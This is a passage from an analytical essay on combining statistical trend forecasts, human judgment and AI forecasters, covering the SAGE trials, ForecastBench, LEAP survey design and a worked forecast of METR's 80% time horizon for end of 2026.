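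That weight is too small to explain the volunteers' poor scores. If they had started with forecasts as good as the chart group's, at 0.23, and moved 14% of the way toward a model that scored 0.39, their average score would have been no worse than 0.86 × 0.23 + 0.14 × 0.39, or about 0.25. This is because a blend of two forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the same weighted average of their scores. The volunteers scored 0.32, so the 2018 trial is poor evidence that seeing a model harms forecasts.

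### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust advice less when it comes from a computer than from a person, or to lose trust in a computer faster after a mistake. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from a computer. A weight of 14% doesn't prove aversion, since people also discount advice from other people. To test for aversion, researchers have to present the same advice labeled as coming from a computer and as coming from a person. Abeliuk and colleagues cite an experiment that did this, in which people discounted a forecast more when it was labeled as statistical.

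In 2018 the model was less accurate than the volunteers, so discounting it was not clearly a mistake. Abeliuk and colleagues simulated what would have happened if people had trusted it more. Forecasts improved where the model was more accurate than most people and got worse where it was not, and the losses were somewhat larger than the gains.

Forecasters therefore benefit from knowing when to trust the model. Abeliuk and colleagues measured forecasters' skill on 126 separate questions. The more skilled half gave the model about 15% of the weight, compared with 7% for the less skilled half, and relied on it more when it was outperforming people. Both groups gave it more weight when it supported what they already believed, but this effect was almost twice as large among the less skilled.

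Seeing a model's forecast can also slow people's response to news. For one question, people forecast the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on June 29, 2018. Those who could see the model's forecast and those who could not began with similar forecasts. As the date approached, the group without the model moved toward the correct answer, while the other group stayed closer to the model's forecast. A technology forecaster who keeps looking at a trend line might similarly react too slowly when the trend breaks.

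### The 2019 trial

The second trial was larger and ran more smoothly. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report results from their system, SAGE, on 398 questions from April to November 2019. They randomly assigned 547 Mechanical Turk workers to see data charts, charts with ARIMA forecasts, or models they could adjust. Charts and forecasts were available for 177 of the questions. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people on a different website, without charts or models. The scores in the table are adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Zero is average, and lower is better.

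| Group | People | Average score | Standard deviation | Cutoff for the best quarter of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | −0.021 | 0.958 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 190 | 0.051 | 0.987 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model forecasts | 158 | 0.039 | 1.143 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | 0.989 | −0.508 |

Benjamin and colleagues concluded that model forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. Average scores hardly differed between groups, but the best quarter of forecasters did better in the group that saw model forecasts than in any other group. Where charts were available, skilled forecasters who saw the model scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for the control group (lower is better).

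This evidence about skill is weak. Scores in the group with model forecasts were more spread out, so it had more very bad scores as well as more very good ones. Picking out the best scores afterward also makes luck look like skill. The 2018 estimates are more convincing on this point because Abeliuk and colleagues used separate questions to measure skill.

The adjustable models were meant to reduce algorithm aversion, since people in earlier experiments had accepted an algorithm more readily if they could change it. Participants could switch models, choose which data to fit or enter their own mean and variance. They rarely did any of this, and the group did not do well on questions with charts. Training was more successful. People who took a half-hour course on probability and on how far to trust a model became more accurate than those who read general articles on forecasting, though the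 trial could not separate the effects of the two lessons.

SAGE's best combined forecast scored 0.3065, about 10% better than the control's best at 0.3398. Little of this gain can be credited to the models with confidence, because the SAGE forecast combined its own participants' answers with the control group's and so drew on about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed the gain in steps. Applying SAGE's averaging method to the control group's forecasts produced 31% of it, adding SAGE's participants raised the total to 97%, and including the models in the average added the last 3%.

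When the comparison is limited to questions that the strongest model covered, averages of forecasts from people who had seen model forecasts scored 6% better than averages from people who had not. Adding the model's forecasts to the average improved scores by another 2% to 3%. No single stage produced a statistically significant gain.

The best averaging method counted the model as eight average people on questions with a time series and as four on other questions. On a time-series question, the model gets half of the weight if eight average people have answered and a tenth if 72 have. An earlier version gave the model a fixed share regardless of how many people had answered. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted forecasters at random to imitate a smaller crowd, including the model limited the loss of accuracy. For a technology team with five experts, this benefit could matter more than the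 small gain from adding the model to the full crowd.

The results may have differed between 2018 and 2019 because the forecasters were different. The 2018 volunteers were much more accurate than the model, so they had little to learn from it. In 2019, the two main models were more accurate than the average human forecast and slightly less accurate than the best average of many people's forecasts. The models' scores also had a correlation of only 0.3 with the crowd's. They did well on different questions, which makes a model more useful when averaged with the crowd's forecasts.

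### Diversity and first estimates

Showing everyone the same forecast makes their answers more alike. In the 2018 trial, the variance of forecasts was 0.052 among people who saw the model and 0.073 among those who did not, so the standard deviation was about 16% smaller for those who saw it. Averaging their answers cannot remove an error they all took from the model. A team might also mistake the narrower spread for real agreement and state too much confidence. In 2019, the averages of people who saw the model were slightly better than those of people who did not, so its information seems to have at least made up for the lost diversity.

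The model can also end up with more weight than the team intended. Suppose eight people each give the model 14% of the weight in their own forecasts, and the team then counts the model as eight more people. The model's total weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14, or 57%. If each person had given it 50%, its total weight would be 75%.

Asking forecasters for a first estimate before showing them the model's forecast would solve this problem. The team would have an independent human forecast to average with the model's, and could see how much each person then changed their estimate and whether the change made it more accurate. But people tend to stick to their first answers, so the model may have less effect.

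Neither trial collected first estimates, so they don't show which order is better. Abeliuk and colleagues mention an experiment in which advice affected people's final judgments more than their research, which suggests that it isn't too late to show people a model after they have gathered their information. A team could collect first estimates, show the model's forecast, collect revisions, and later compare the accuracy of the revisions with that of a plain average of the first estimates and the model's forecast. If the revisions are no more accurate, the team can stop collecting them.

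### Language models as assistants

Forecasters can discuss a forecast with a language model, which they can't do with a chart of a trend line. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of commercial flights and the number of AI papers on a research website. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to follow the habits of superforecasters. Another could consult the same model, but told to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

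Errors were 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower with the biased one. The biased assistant did better only because of a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price and gave numbers that were far too low. The biased assistant tended to suggest high numbers, and the median forecast in its group was about 100,000 times as high as in the others. Without that question, errors were 41% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 29% lower with the biased one, but Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude it only after seeing the results.

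The biased assistant still helped on the other questions, although its own forecasts were poor. Its forecast for the number of refugees and migrants crossing the Mediterranean was more than five times too high. Schoenegger and colleagues think discussing numbers with any capable model may make people deliberate more. Another possibility is that even a bad estimate keeps people from guessing wildly about an unfamiliar quantity. An engineer forecasting battery prices already knows roughly what they are, so would probably benefit less.

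The superforecasting assistant's own forecasts were about half the true value for two fast-growing quantities, the hash rate and the number of AI papers. Its training data ended in April 2023, it had no internet access, and participants were forecasting for December. Its forecasts may have been low because it had no data on how much both had grown since April. A team should therefore give an assistant the latest data before asking it about a fast-growing technology.

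Less skilled people gained no more than skilled ones, though the skill test had only three questions. The effect on the crowd's accuracy was unclear because it changed direction when the hash-rate question was removed. Every group had an assistant, so the trial can't rule out that the control group's weak model made its forecasts worse.

### Language models that adjust a forecast

Researchers have since had language models revise statistical forecasts in place of a human planner. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 71 kinds of task in which a written note contains information missing from the data, such as a coming heat wave. Thirteen of the models forecast better when they corrected a statistical forecast than when they started from scratch, with errors up to 50% lower. The smallest models sometimes made the statistical forecast worse. Gemini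 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, did slightly better when it started from scratch.

Many models explained correctly how the note should change the forecast but then failed to change the numbers to match. Ashok and colleagues call this the execution gap. Even the best models both explained the effect correctly and greatly improved the forecast in only 75% of tasks. The note always mattered, so the tasks did not test whether a language model can leave a good forecast alone, which human planners often fail to do.

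*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) reports a more realistic test, in which the extra information did not always help. The statistical model Chronos-2 forecast seven series from their past values alone. GPT-5 mini then adjusted the forecasts using related data such as weather, expected demand for electricity or store promotions. The table compares the mean squared errors of the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts.

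| Series | Simple adjustment | Adjustment using checked experience |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices in five markets | 4% to 20% lower | 6% to 29% lower |
| Electricity use | 8% higher | 17% lower |
| Retail sales | 2% lower | 29% lower |

"Checked experience" means the system reviewed its work once the outcome was known. It wrote four alternative judgments about how each piece of related data should have affected the forecast, tested them alongside its original judgment, and saved the best one only if it beat the unadjusted forecast. In later forecasts, it could consult the saved judgments from similar cases. Saving only the original judgments that had helped was much less reliable. On retail sales, the error was then 59% higher than with no adjustment, perhaps because some of those judgments had helped by luck. Companies that keep records of their planners' successful adjustments could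 make the same mistake.

Part of the language model's advantage came from having data that Chronos-2 lacked. When Kwon and colleagues gave the related data directly to Chronos-2, its squared error on German electricity prices was less than half that of the language model's adjusted forecast. The language model did better when one of the related series was misaligned by 12 hours, and on three other datasets where the extra data had not helped Chronos-2. A team with clean, relevant data should therefore try adding them to the statistical model before using a language model to adjust its output.

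The gain can be large when the baseline lacks an obvious fact, such as the timing of a holiday. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* reports that its agent cut the average error of an airline ticket forecast by 88% during the 2026 Spring Festival. The agent used sales from the same point in the previous year's lunar calendar, which the baseline had ignored. This result covers one holiday on one Chinese air route, and a statistical model with holiday dates had already removed about 40% of the error.

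### Who should supply the judgment?

If language models can forecast as well as skilled people, a team has less reason to ask people to revise a model's forecast. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, continually compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from data series, such as stock prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On data-series questions, 17 entries ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results.

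Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison between superforecasters and newer AI systems. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' work to clients, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute extends their 2024 results statistically to compare them with newer AI systems, and agrees that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in the fall of 2026.

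Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with those prices and found that 442 of them scored worse than the price they were given. Most entrants made the forecast worse by departing from the market price. None clearly beat the price after a correction for the number of comparisons, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

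A tournament run by Metaculus from January to April 2026 avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions live and could discuss them, and the AI systems could not see their answers. The professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a yes-or-no question, that margin means giving the correct answer about 1.3% more probability, such as 60.8% instead of 60%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, or about 22% more probability. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system in 2026.

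For short-range questions with public information, a team can therefore reasonably let a good AI system make the first adjustment to a trend forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together. The team can test whether the combination helps by saving the AI's forecast before anyone changes it. People are most likely to add something when they have private information, but their advantage may not last. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that in chess, a person could improve on a computer's play for only about ten years.

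Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus tournament shows how well AI systems forecast a technology five or ten years ahead. The instructions given to the AI systems could matter a great deal in such long-range forecasts. Metaculus told the AI systems it ran itself that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sensible advice for its tournament, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. Giving the same instruction to an AI system that is adjusting a steep technology trend would anchor its forecast to the status quo.

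## Whether AI forecasting tournaments should show trend extrapolations by default

The organizers of an AI forecasting tournament could show a trend extrapolation with a range by default on every question about a quantity. A published rule would determine both the extrapolation and the range. The rule would have to specify the data series, start date, scale and model, and how to calculate the range from past errors. It should also set a minimum number of data points, below which forecasters see no trend, and a date on which the organizers save the trend for scoring. Forecasters could follow the trend, adjust it or ignore it.

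### What forecasters see now

In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, panelists see background information, past data and the rules for resolving each question. They enter forecasts by typing them or dragging points on a time-series chart. The table lists some of what *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports they saw in 2025.

| Measure | Latest figure shown | Other forecasts shown | Median expert forecast for 2030 |
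|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 19% | None | 75% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 0.27% | None | 20% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% | None | 18% |
| US electricity used for AI | 1% | Several, including about 10% by 2030 | 7% |
| US white-collar jobs | 1.6% growth in a year | Link to official projections for 2033 | 2% growth in six years |

The institute compared the jobs forecast with a trend only when it reported the results. A recent linear trend implied growth of 6.8%.

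Metaculus shows users the crowd's forecast. At one point, its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) displayed a median of 65.7% and quartiles of 52% and 78.5% next to a column for the user's own prediction. Only 15 people had answered, and the best score in the AI Digest's records turned out to be 40.7%. Another Metaculus question, *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, has a space for a current estimate and lets users add factors that might influence the forecast.

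The AI Digest's 2025 survey gave respondents figures meant to be current, though some were outdated. Its 2026 survey covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, according to Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. None of the three organizations attaches a fitted trend to every question by default. But people who see the current record or the crowd's median already have a number to anchor on, so leaving out the trend does not prevent anchoring.

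### The case for a standard trend

Many forecasters extrapolate even when a tournament doesn't show them an extrapolation, and they start from different points in the data. One LEAP question asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would mention AI methods in 2030, and panelists saw charts of the share from 1985 to 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many people with high forecasts emphasized the rapid rise since 2015, while those with low forecasts often questioned relying on past trends. If all panelists saw the same extrapolation, each could say how far they expected the share to depart from it, and why. Readers could then tell whether panelists disagreed about causes or had just started their trends at different dates.

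Showing a trend might also counter status-quo anchoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP question about METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies doubling about every 216 days, slower than even METR's trend since 2019, in which the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days. At 196 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027. The median expert expected that in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. Experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but showing them the trend would have made it obvious that they were forecasting one.

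Third, a trend gives forecasters a score to beat. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project came 10th of 413 people in the AI Digest's 2025 survey, but that ranking doesn't show whether he beat a simple trend. Dominus could compare ForecastBench entrants with market prices only because the prices were on record. However, organizers can get this benefit without showing the trend before the question closes, as long as they save it in advance.

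### The case against

If hundreds of forecasters move toward the same curve, their forecasts become less varied, as happened in the 2018 trial of the SAGE system. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a single unexpected speed-up or slowdown would make the curves for many questions wrong at once.

LEAP's electricity question suggests that displaying a forecast might pull people's answers toward it. The institute reports that many panelists anchored on projections from institutions. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 7%, almost exactly the midpoint of one range on the page, 4.6% to 9.1%. That range was for all data centers, but the question covered only servers specialized for AI. Panelists also saw Epoch AI's estimate of about 10% for AI. Because there was no comparison group, it is unclear whether they would have settled on 7% without seeing either figure.

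The organizers' choice of curve could also steer the result. For white-collar jobs, repeating the latest year's growth for six years gives about 10%, compared with 6.8% from the linear trend in LEAP's report. The choice matters far more for time horizons. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, METR's doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024 give horizons of about 3.7, 5.8 and 10.9 hours at the end of the year. (These doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so this assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate.)

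How much a displayed trend can help or harm forecasts depends on the weight people give it. Suppose an expert's own forecast is 3.4 hours, and the expert averages it with the trend on a logarithmic scale. If the expert gives the trend 14% of the weight, as SAGE's volunteers did in 2018, the combined forecast is 3.4 hours with the slowest trend and 4.0 hours with the fastest. At 50%, the combined forecasts are 3.5 and 6.1 hours.

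Displayed figures also go out of date. On May 8, three days before the LEAP survey closed, METR posted an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Extending the latest record at the rate since 2023 would then have given an end-of-year forecast of about 11 hours, up from about 6. A regression line through all the models would have moved much less. If the organizers update the trend during a survey, people who answer on different days see different forecasts, so the organizers need to save the version each person saw.

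Even past data can be wrong, and a trend fitted to wrong figures would carry the mistake into the forecast. LEAP's 2% figure for work hours came from an early version of a study, and the midpoint of a later version's range was 4.1%. In the table for blue-collar jobs, the organizers gave a 2024 total of 4,530,000 instead of 4,178,000. The page gave the correct growth rate, 2.67%, but anyone who calculated the rate from the totals would have got 11%.

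The measure may change too. Epoch AI has revised its mathematics benchmark, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now describes a base set of 295 problems. If Epoch AI changes the problems beyond adding a harder tier, LEAP's rules call for testing AI on the original set from April 2025. A trend fitted to scores on the new set would then forecast a different quantity from the one in the question.

Answer ranges can become outdated in the same way. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, which copied the AI Digest's question, had 89% of its probability on the top range, 30% to 100%. It directed traders to a duplicate market with more suitable ranges.

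### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

A dispute about LEAP's first survey shows how much a question's framing can matter. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-winning novels and compress years of research into days, weeks or months. Panelists then forecast what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched AI's capabilities. On average, they forecast 23% for the rapid scenario.

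The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a share of panelists is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 25% chance, that 90% of the panel would recognize it if it happened, and that 10% would choose "rapid" even if it did not. The expected share is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, which is the best answer if the organizers score by squared error, as titotal says they do. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 10%, and neither answer matches the 25% chance the panelist gives to rapid progress.

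At least one superforecaster admitted to answering a different question from the one asked. The institute corrected its wording but defended the design, because organizers can check a forecast of the panel's vote but can't objectively score a person's own view of whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, a LEAP author, added that even a panelist who will always choose "rapid" can give useful information about what the others will say. titotal accepted that scoring was valuable but recommended also asking for each person's own probability.

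Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the scenarios themselves. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by 2030 well below 0.1% and argued that such an ambitious lowest option could bias the answers. The organizers replied that "best match" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario.

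This is good evidence that readers can misunderstand a question, but it doesn't measure anchoring, because no group saw a different set of scenarios. An earlier survey by the institute did compare two formats, and the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Very small probabilities are unusually sensitive to format, so a trend line on a benchmark question would probably have a much smaller effect.

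### Four alternatives to a single default curve

Organizers could hide the trend until a forecaster has given a first estimate. Economists use this order in experiments on trust in central banks. Participants see three years of a bank's past inflation forecasts beside the outcomes, make their own forecast, then see the bank's new one and can revise theirs. A tournament could likewise show how accurate its trend rule has been. The main drawback is the added time, since a LEAP survey already takes the median expert 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90. However, LEAP lets people edit their forecasts for a short period, so the organizers could reveal the trend then and save both answers.

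Showing several curves makes the uncertainty about the start date visible. For the METR question, forecasters would see 3.7, 5.8 and 10.9 hours instead of one number. But many people might pick the middle curve, and the dispute over LEAP's scenarios suggests that the lowest option can affect what people consider slow. The chart should therefore include a no-change line, so that someone who expects a plateau doesn't have to forecast below every curve.

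In a third design, organizers show the trend to a random half of the forecasters. The other half keep independent views, and organizers can compare the two halves on every question to see how far the trend moved forecasts. If there are prizes for accuracy, forecasters should compete only within their own half, because seeing the trend may give one half an advantage.

The organizers could also hide the trend from forecasters and average it with the crowd's median after the question closes. This keeps the forecasts completely independent of the trend, and the organizers can test different weights later without asking anyone to forecast again. But forecasters get no help calculating growth, and they won't explain in writing why they expect the trend to break. Those explanations may be more useful to a policymaker than a small gain in accuracy.

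### An experiment that could decide

LEAP is large enough for a test, with 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in its second survey. The organizers could randomly assign each person to one of three groups and reshuffle the groups for each question, so that differences in people's general skill affect the results less.

| Group | Before the first estimate | Before the revision |
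|---|---|---|
| Control | Past data | No new information |
| Late trend | Past data | Trend and range |
| Early trend | Past data, trend and range | No new information |

Every forecaster would get a chance to revise, because a second look may improve a forecast even without new information. Half of each trend group would see a curve fitted to the full record, and the other half would see a curve fitted to recent years. The difference between the two halves' forecasts would measure how much the organizers' choice of period influences forecasters.

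The main outcome should be the error of each group's median, on a logarithmic scale for quantities that can grow severalfold. LEAP also collects 25th and 75th percentiles and has a scoring rule for them, so the organizers could check whether seeing the trend makes people overconfident. The most important comparison is between the trend groups' medians and the control group's median averaged with the same trend, using a weight fixed in advance. If that average is just as accurate, showing people the trend has no advantage in accuracy over averaging it in afterward.

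One tournament round would be enough to estimate how much seeing a trend extrapolation changes people's forecasts, but not whether it makes them more accurate. If AI advanced quickly that year, a high extrapolation would do well on almost every AI question. Adding panelists doesn't solve this, because they all forecast the same outcomes. Suppose that a single surprise each year affects all the AI questions in the same way, and that showing the trend is equally likely to help or hurt accuracy. The chance of it helping every year would then fall below 5% only after five years (to 1 in 32).

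The organizers could get an answer sooner by adding questions on unrelated technologies, such as battery prices, heat pump sales and the cost of DNA sequencing. They could also show forecasters old technology series with the names and dates removed, then immediately score the forecasts against what happened next. The old series would provide many more independent outcomes, but forecasters couldn't use domain knowledge, so this would test only how well they read and adjust a trend.

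## A worked forecast of one AI measure

This section applies all the steps to one question from LEAP's spring 2026 survey: what will be the longest 80% time horizon that METR reports by the end of 2026? An 80% horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The forecast date is April 20, 2026, when the survey opened. The longest that METR had reported by then was 1.5 hours, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had added to its chart five days earlier. Every input below was public that day except the panel's answers.

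### The trend forecast

In January, METR published three doubling times: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 131-day figure comes from the longest record based on a single set of tasks. That is a good reason to use it, and a forecaster could have given that reason in advance.

From April 20 to December 31 is 255 days, or 1.95 doublings. The forecast is therefore 1.5 × 2^1.95, which is 5.8 hours.

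METR calculated these rates for the 50% horizon, but it describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. As a rough check, the 80% horizon rose from 37 seconds for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 90 minutes about three years later. That is 7.2 doublings, or one every 152 days, which would give a forecast of 4.8 hours. METR also published the 131-day rate before it corrected its fitting code in March. Allowing for the correction would lengthen the doubling time by about 5% and lower the forecast from 5.8 to 5.4 hours. The example keeps the published rate, so its forecast may be a little high.

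METR's confidence interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of 4.5 to 7.8 hours. This is too narrow because it treats the starting value as exact. A horizon for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two either way, which is one doubling. That uncertainty enters twice, once for Gemini 3.1 Pro and once for whichever model holds the record in December. The uncertain growth rate adds about 0.4 doublings. If the three errors are independent, the 95% range is

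√(0.4² + 1² + 1²) = 1.47 doublings either way

For an 80% range, the margin shrinks to 0.96 doublings either way, or a factor of 1.95, so the forecast runs from 3.0 to 11.3 hours. The two measurement errors probably partly cancel, since both models would attempt many of the same tasks. But the range doesn't account for any real speed-up or slowdown in AI progress.

### The panel's forecast and the average

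The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. The survey ran until May 11, so these answers don't meet the rule of using only information from April 20. Anyone who answered in the last days could have seen METR's next result, which doubled the record, so the medians may be slightly higher than those the panel would have given on the first day.

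The geometric mean of the expert and superforecaster medians is 3.45 hours. The two groups answered the same question from much the same information, so it makes sense to count them as one source. Counting them separately would give human judgment two thirds of the weight and lower the combined forecast to 4.1 hours.

There was no record of how accurately the panel and the trend had forecast this series, so equal weights are the natural choice. The trend forecast is 1.95 doublings and the panel's is 1.20. Their average is 1.57 doublings, which gives a combined forecast of 4.5 hours.

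### One adjustment

Claude Opus 4.6's jump to a 50% horizon of about 12 hours does not justify a separate adjustment to the forecast, even though, as Cotra pointed out in March, the model came only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. The 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecast also already includes this progress, because it starts from 1.5 hours, which is above Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. Opus 4.6 may still be a sign of faster growth, but that belongs in the scenario weights, and adjusting for it here as well would count it twice.

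A better candidate is how METR measures the horizon. In its March note on modeling choices, METR showed that a few failures on very easy tasks inflate 50% horizons and make 80% horizons too low. Without those failures, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would almost double, to over two hours. Some reasonable alternative curves have a similar effect. If METR adopted one of them before December, the reported record would rise even if AI did not improve.

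This passes the test for an adjustment because it rests on a published fact that the trend leaves out and that few panelists probably considered. The adjustment should be upward. To estimate its size, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that METR changes its curve in time, and that the change would raise the record by 50%, or 0.58 doublings. The expected effect is 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.15 doublings, or about 11%, which raises the forecast from 4.5 to 4.9 hours. Both the chance and the 50% are guesses, so another forecaster could reasonably adjust by 5% or 20% instead of 11%.

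### Three scenarios

A mixture forecast shows how likely much higher or lower outcomes are. The three scenarios in the table use METR's three doubling times, and each median includes the 11% adjustment. Each scenario's range covers only the two measurement errors, because the differences between scenarios represent the uncertainty about growth. Eight hours is a useful threshold because LEAP also asked when AI would reach it.

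| Scenario | Doubling time | Weight | Median | 80% range | Chance of passing 8 hours | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | 196 days | 0.50 | 4.1 hours | 2.2 to 7.8 | 9% | 0.045 |
| Continuation | 131 days | 0.35 | 6.4 hours | 3.4 to 12.1 | 33% | 0.115 |
| Faster growth | 89 days | 0.15 | 12.1 hours | 6.4 to 22.9 | 80% | 0.119 |
| Mixture | | 1.00 | 5.5 hours | 2.6 to 12.9 | 28% | 0.279 |

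Slower growth gets half the weight because the panel's forecast is close to it, and the panel had half the weight in the average. Continuation gets most of the rest. The 89-day rate comes from a shorter record, and Opus 4.6 is only modest evidence that it will last.

The mixture's median is higher than the adjusted average of 4.9 hours, partly because the average had no scenario for faster growth. The mixture has no scenario for a plateau, in which the record would stay at 1.5 hours. Giving a plateau a 5% chance would lower the probability of passing eight hours only from 28% to 27%.

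### Other start dates and other weights

The next table gives the average of trend and panel, before the adjustment, for each of METR's start dates and three possible weights.

| Start of the trend | Trend alone | Trend weight 25% | Trend weight 50% | Trend weight 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.7 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 2023 | 5.8 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.5 hours | 5.1 hours |
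| 2024 | 10.9 hours | 4.6 hours | 6.1 hours | 8.2 hours |

The weights hardly matter with a 2019 start, because the trend and the panel nearly agree, but with a 2024 start, raising the weight from 25% to 75% almost doubles the forecast. The adjustment took the most argument, but it changes the forecast by less than the choice of start year or weight can.

The forecast also depends on the scenario weights. A forecaster who gave slower growth a weight of 0.25, continuation 0.5 and faster growth 0.25 would get a median of 6.6 hours and a 39% chance of passing eight hours.

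### What METR has reported since

On May 8, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The record had doubled in 18 days, whereas the fastest scenario implied a rise of only about 15% over that period.

The result is weak evidence about which scenario is right because, with the same allowance for measurement error, it was almost as unlikely under faster growth as under slower growth. Updating moves the weights only from 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 to 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. The higher starting level changes the forecast far more. Restarting from 3.1 hours on May 8 gives 7.2, 10.9 and 19.6 hours by the end of the year under the three doubling times. Part of the jump may have been measurement error, so these figures could easily be too high.

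Mythos was still the latest addition to METR's chart over the summer. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but tested its capabilities on five difficult tasks instead of the full suite. One was a contest to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. Such tests help measure AI research skills, but they don't add a data point to the series.

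In METR's November update, which added much longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That figure is second-hand and comes without a success rate.

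If the record 50% horizon is about 40 hours in late November, the record 80% horizon would be roughly 4 to 10 hours. This range assumes that the 80% horizon is between about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, and about a quarter, as it was for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these 80% figures, only the 3.1 hours is a published result on the tasks METR was using in April.

### Scoring each stage

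The table shows how far off each forecast would be if the final record were 3.1, 4 or 10 hours. It lists a forecast that is half the outcome as "2.0 times too low".

| Stage | Forecast | Outcome of 3.1 hours | Outcome of 4 hours | Outcome of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours | 2.1 times too low | 2.7 times too low | 6.7 times too low |
| Panel | 3.45 hours | 1.1 times too high | 1.2 times too low | 2.9 times too low |
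| Average | 4.5 hours | 1.4 times too high | 1.1 times too high | 2.2 times too low |
| Average with adjustment | 4.9 hours | 1.6 times too high | 1.2 times too high | 2.0 times too low |
| Mixture (median) | 5.5 hours | 1.8 times too high | 1.4 times too high | 1.8 times too low |
| Trend | 5.8 hours | 1.9 times too high | 1.4 times too high | 1.7 times too low |

The no-change forecast is already certain to be the least accurate, because every other forecast would have a smaller error at 3.1 hours or any higher outcome. The panel's forecast will be more accurate than the trend's if the record ends below 4.5 hours, and less accurate if it ends above that. The adjustment improves accuracy only if the record ends above 4.7 hours.

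Even then, a better score would not prove that the adjustment was sound. The adjustment was based on the chance that METR would change its curve, but a high record could instead come from better AI or from the new tasks. To test the reasoning, an analyst would have to fit the old and new curves to the same model's results. The 28% chance that the record passes eight hours by December 31 is easier to score. Its Brier score will be 0.52 if that happens and 0.08 if it does not.

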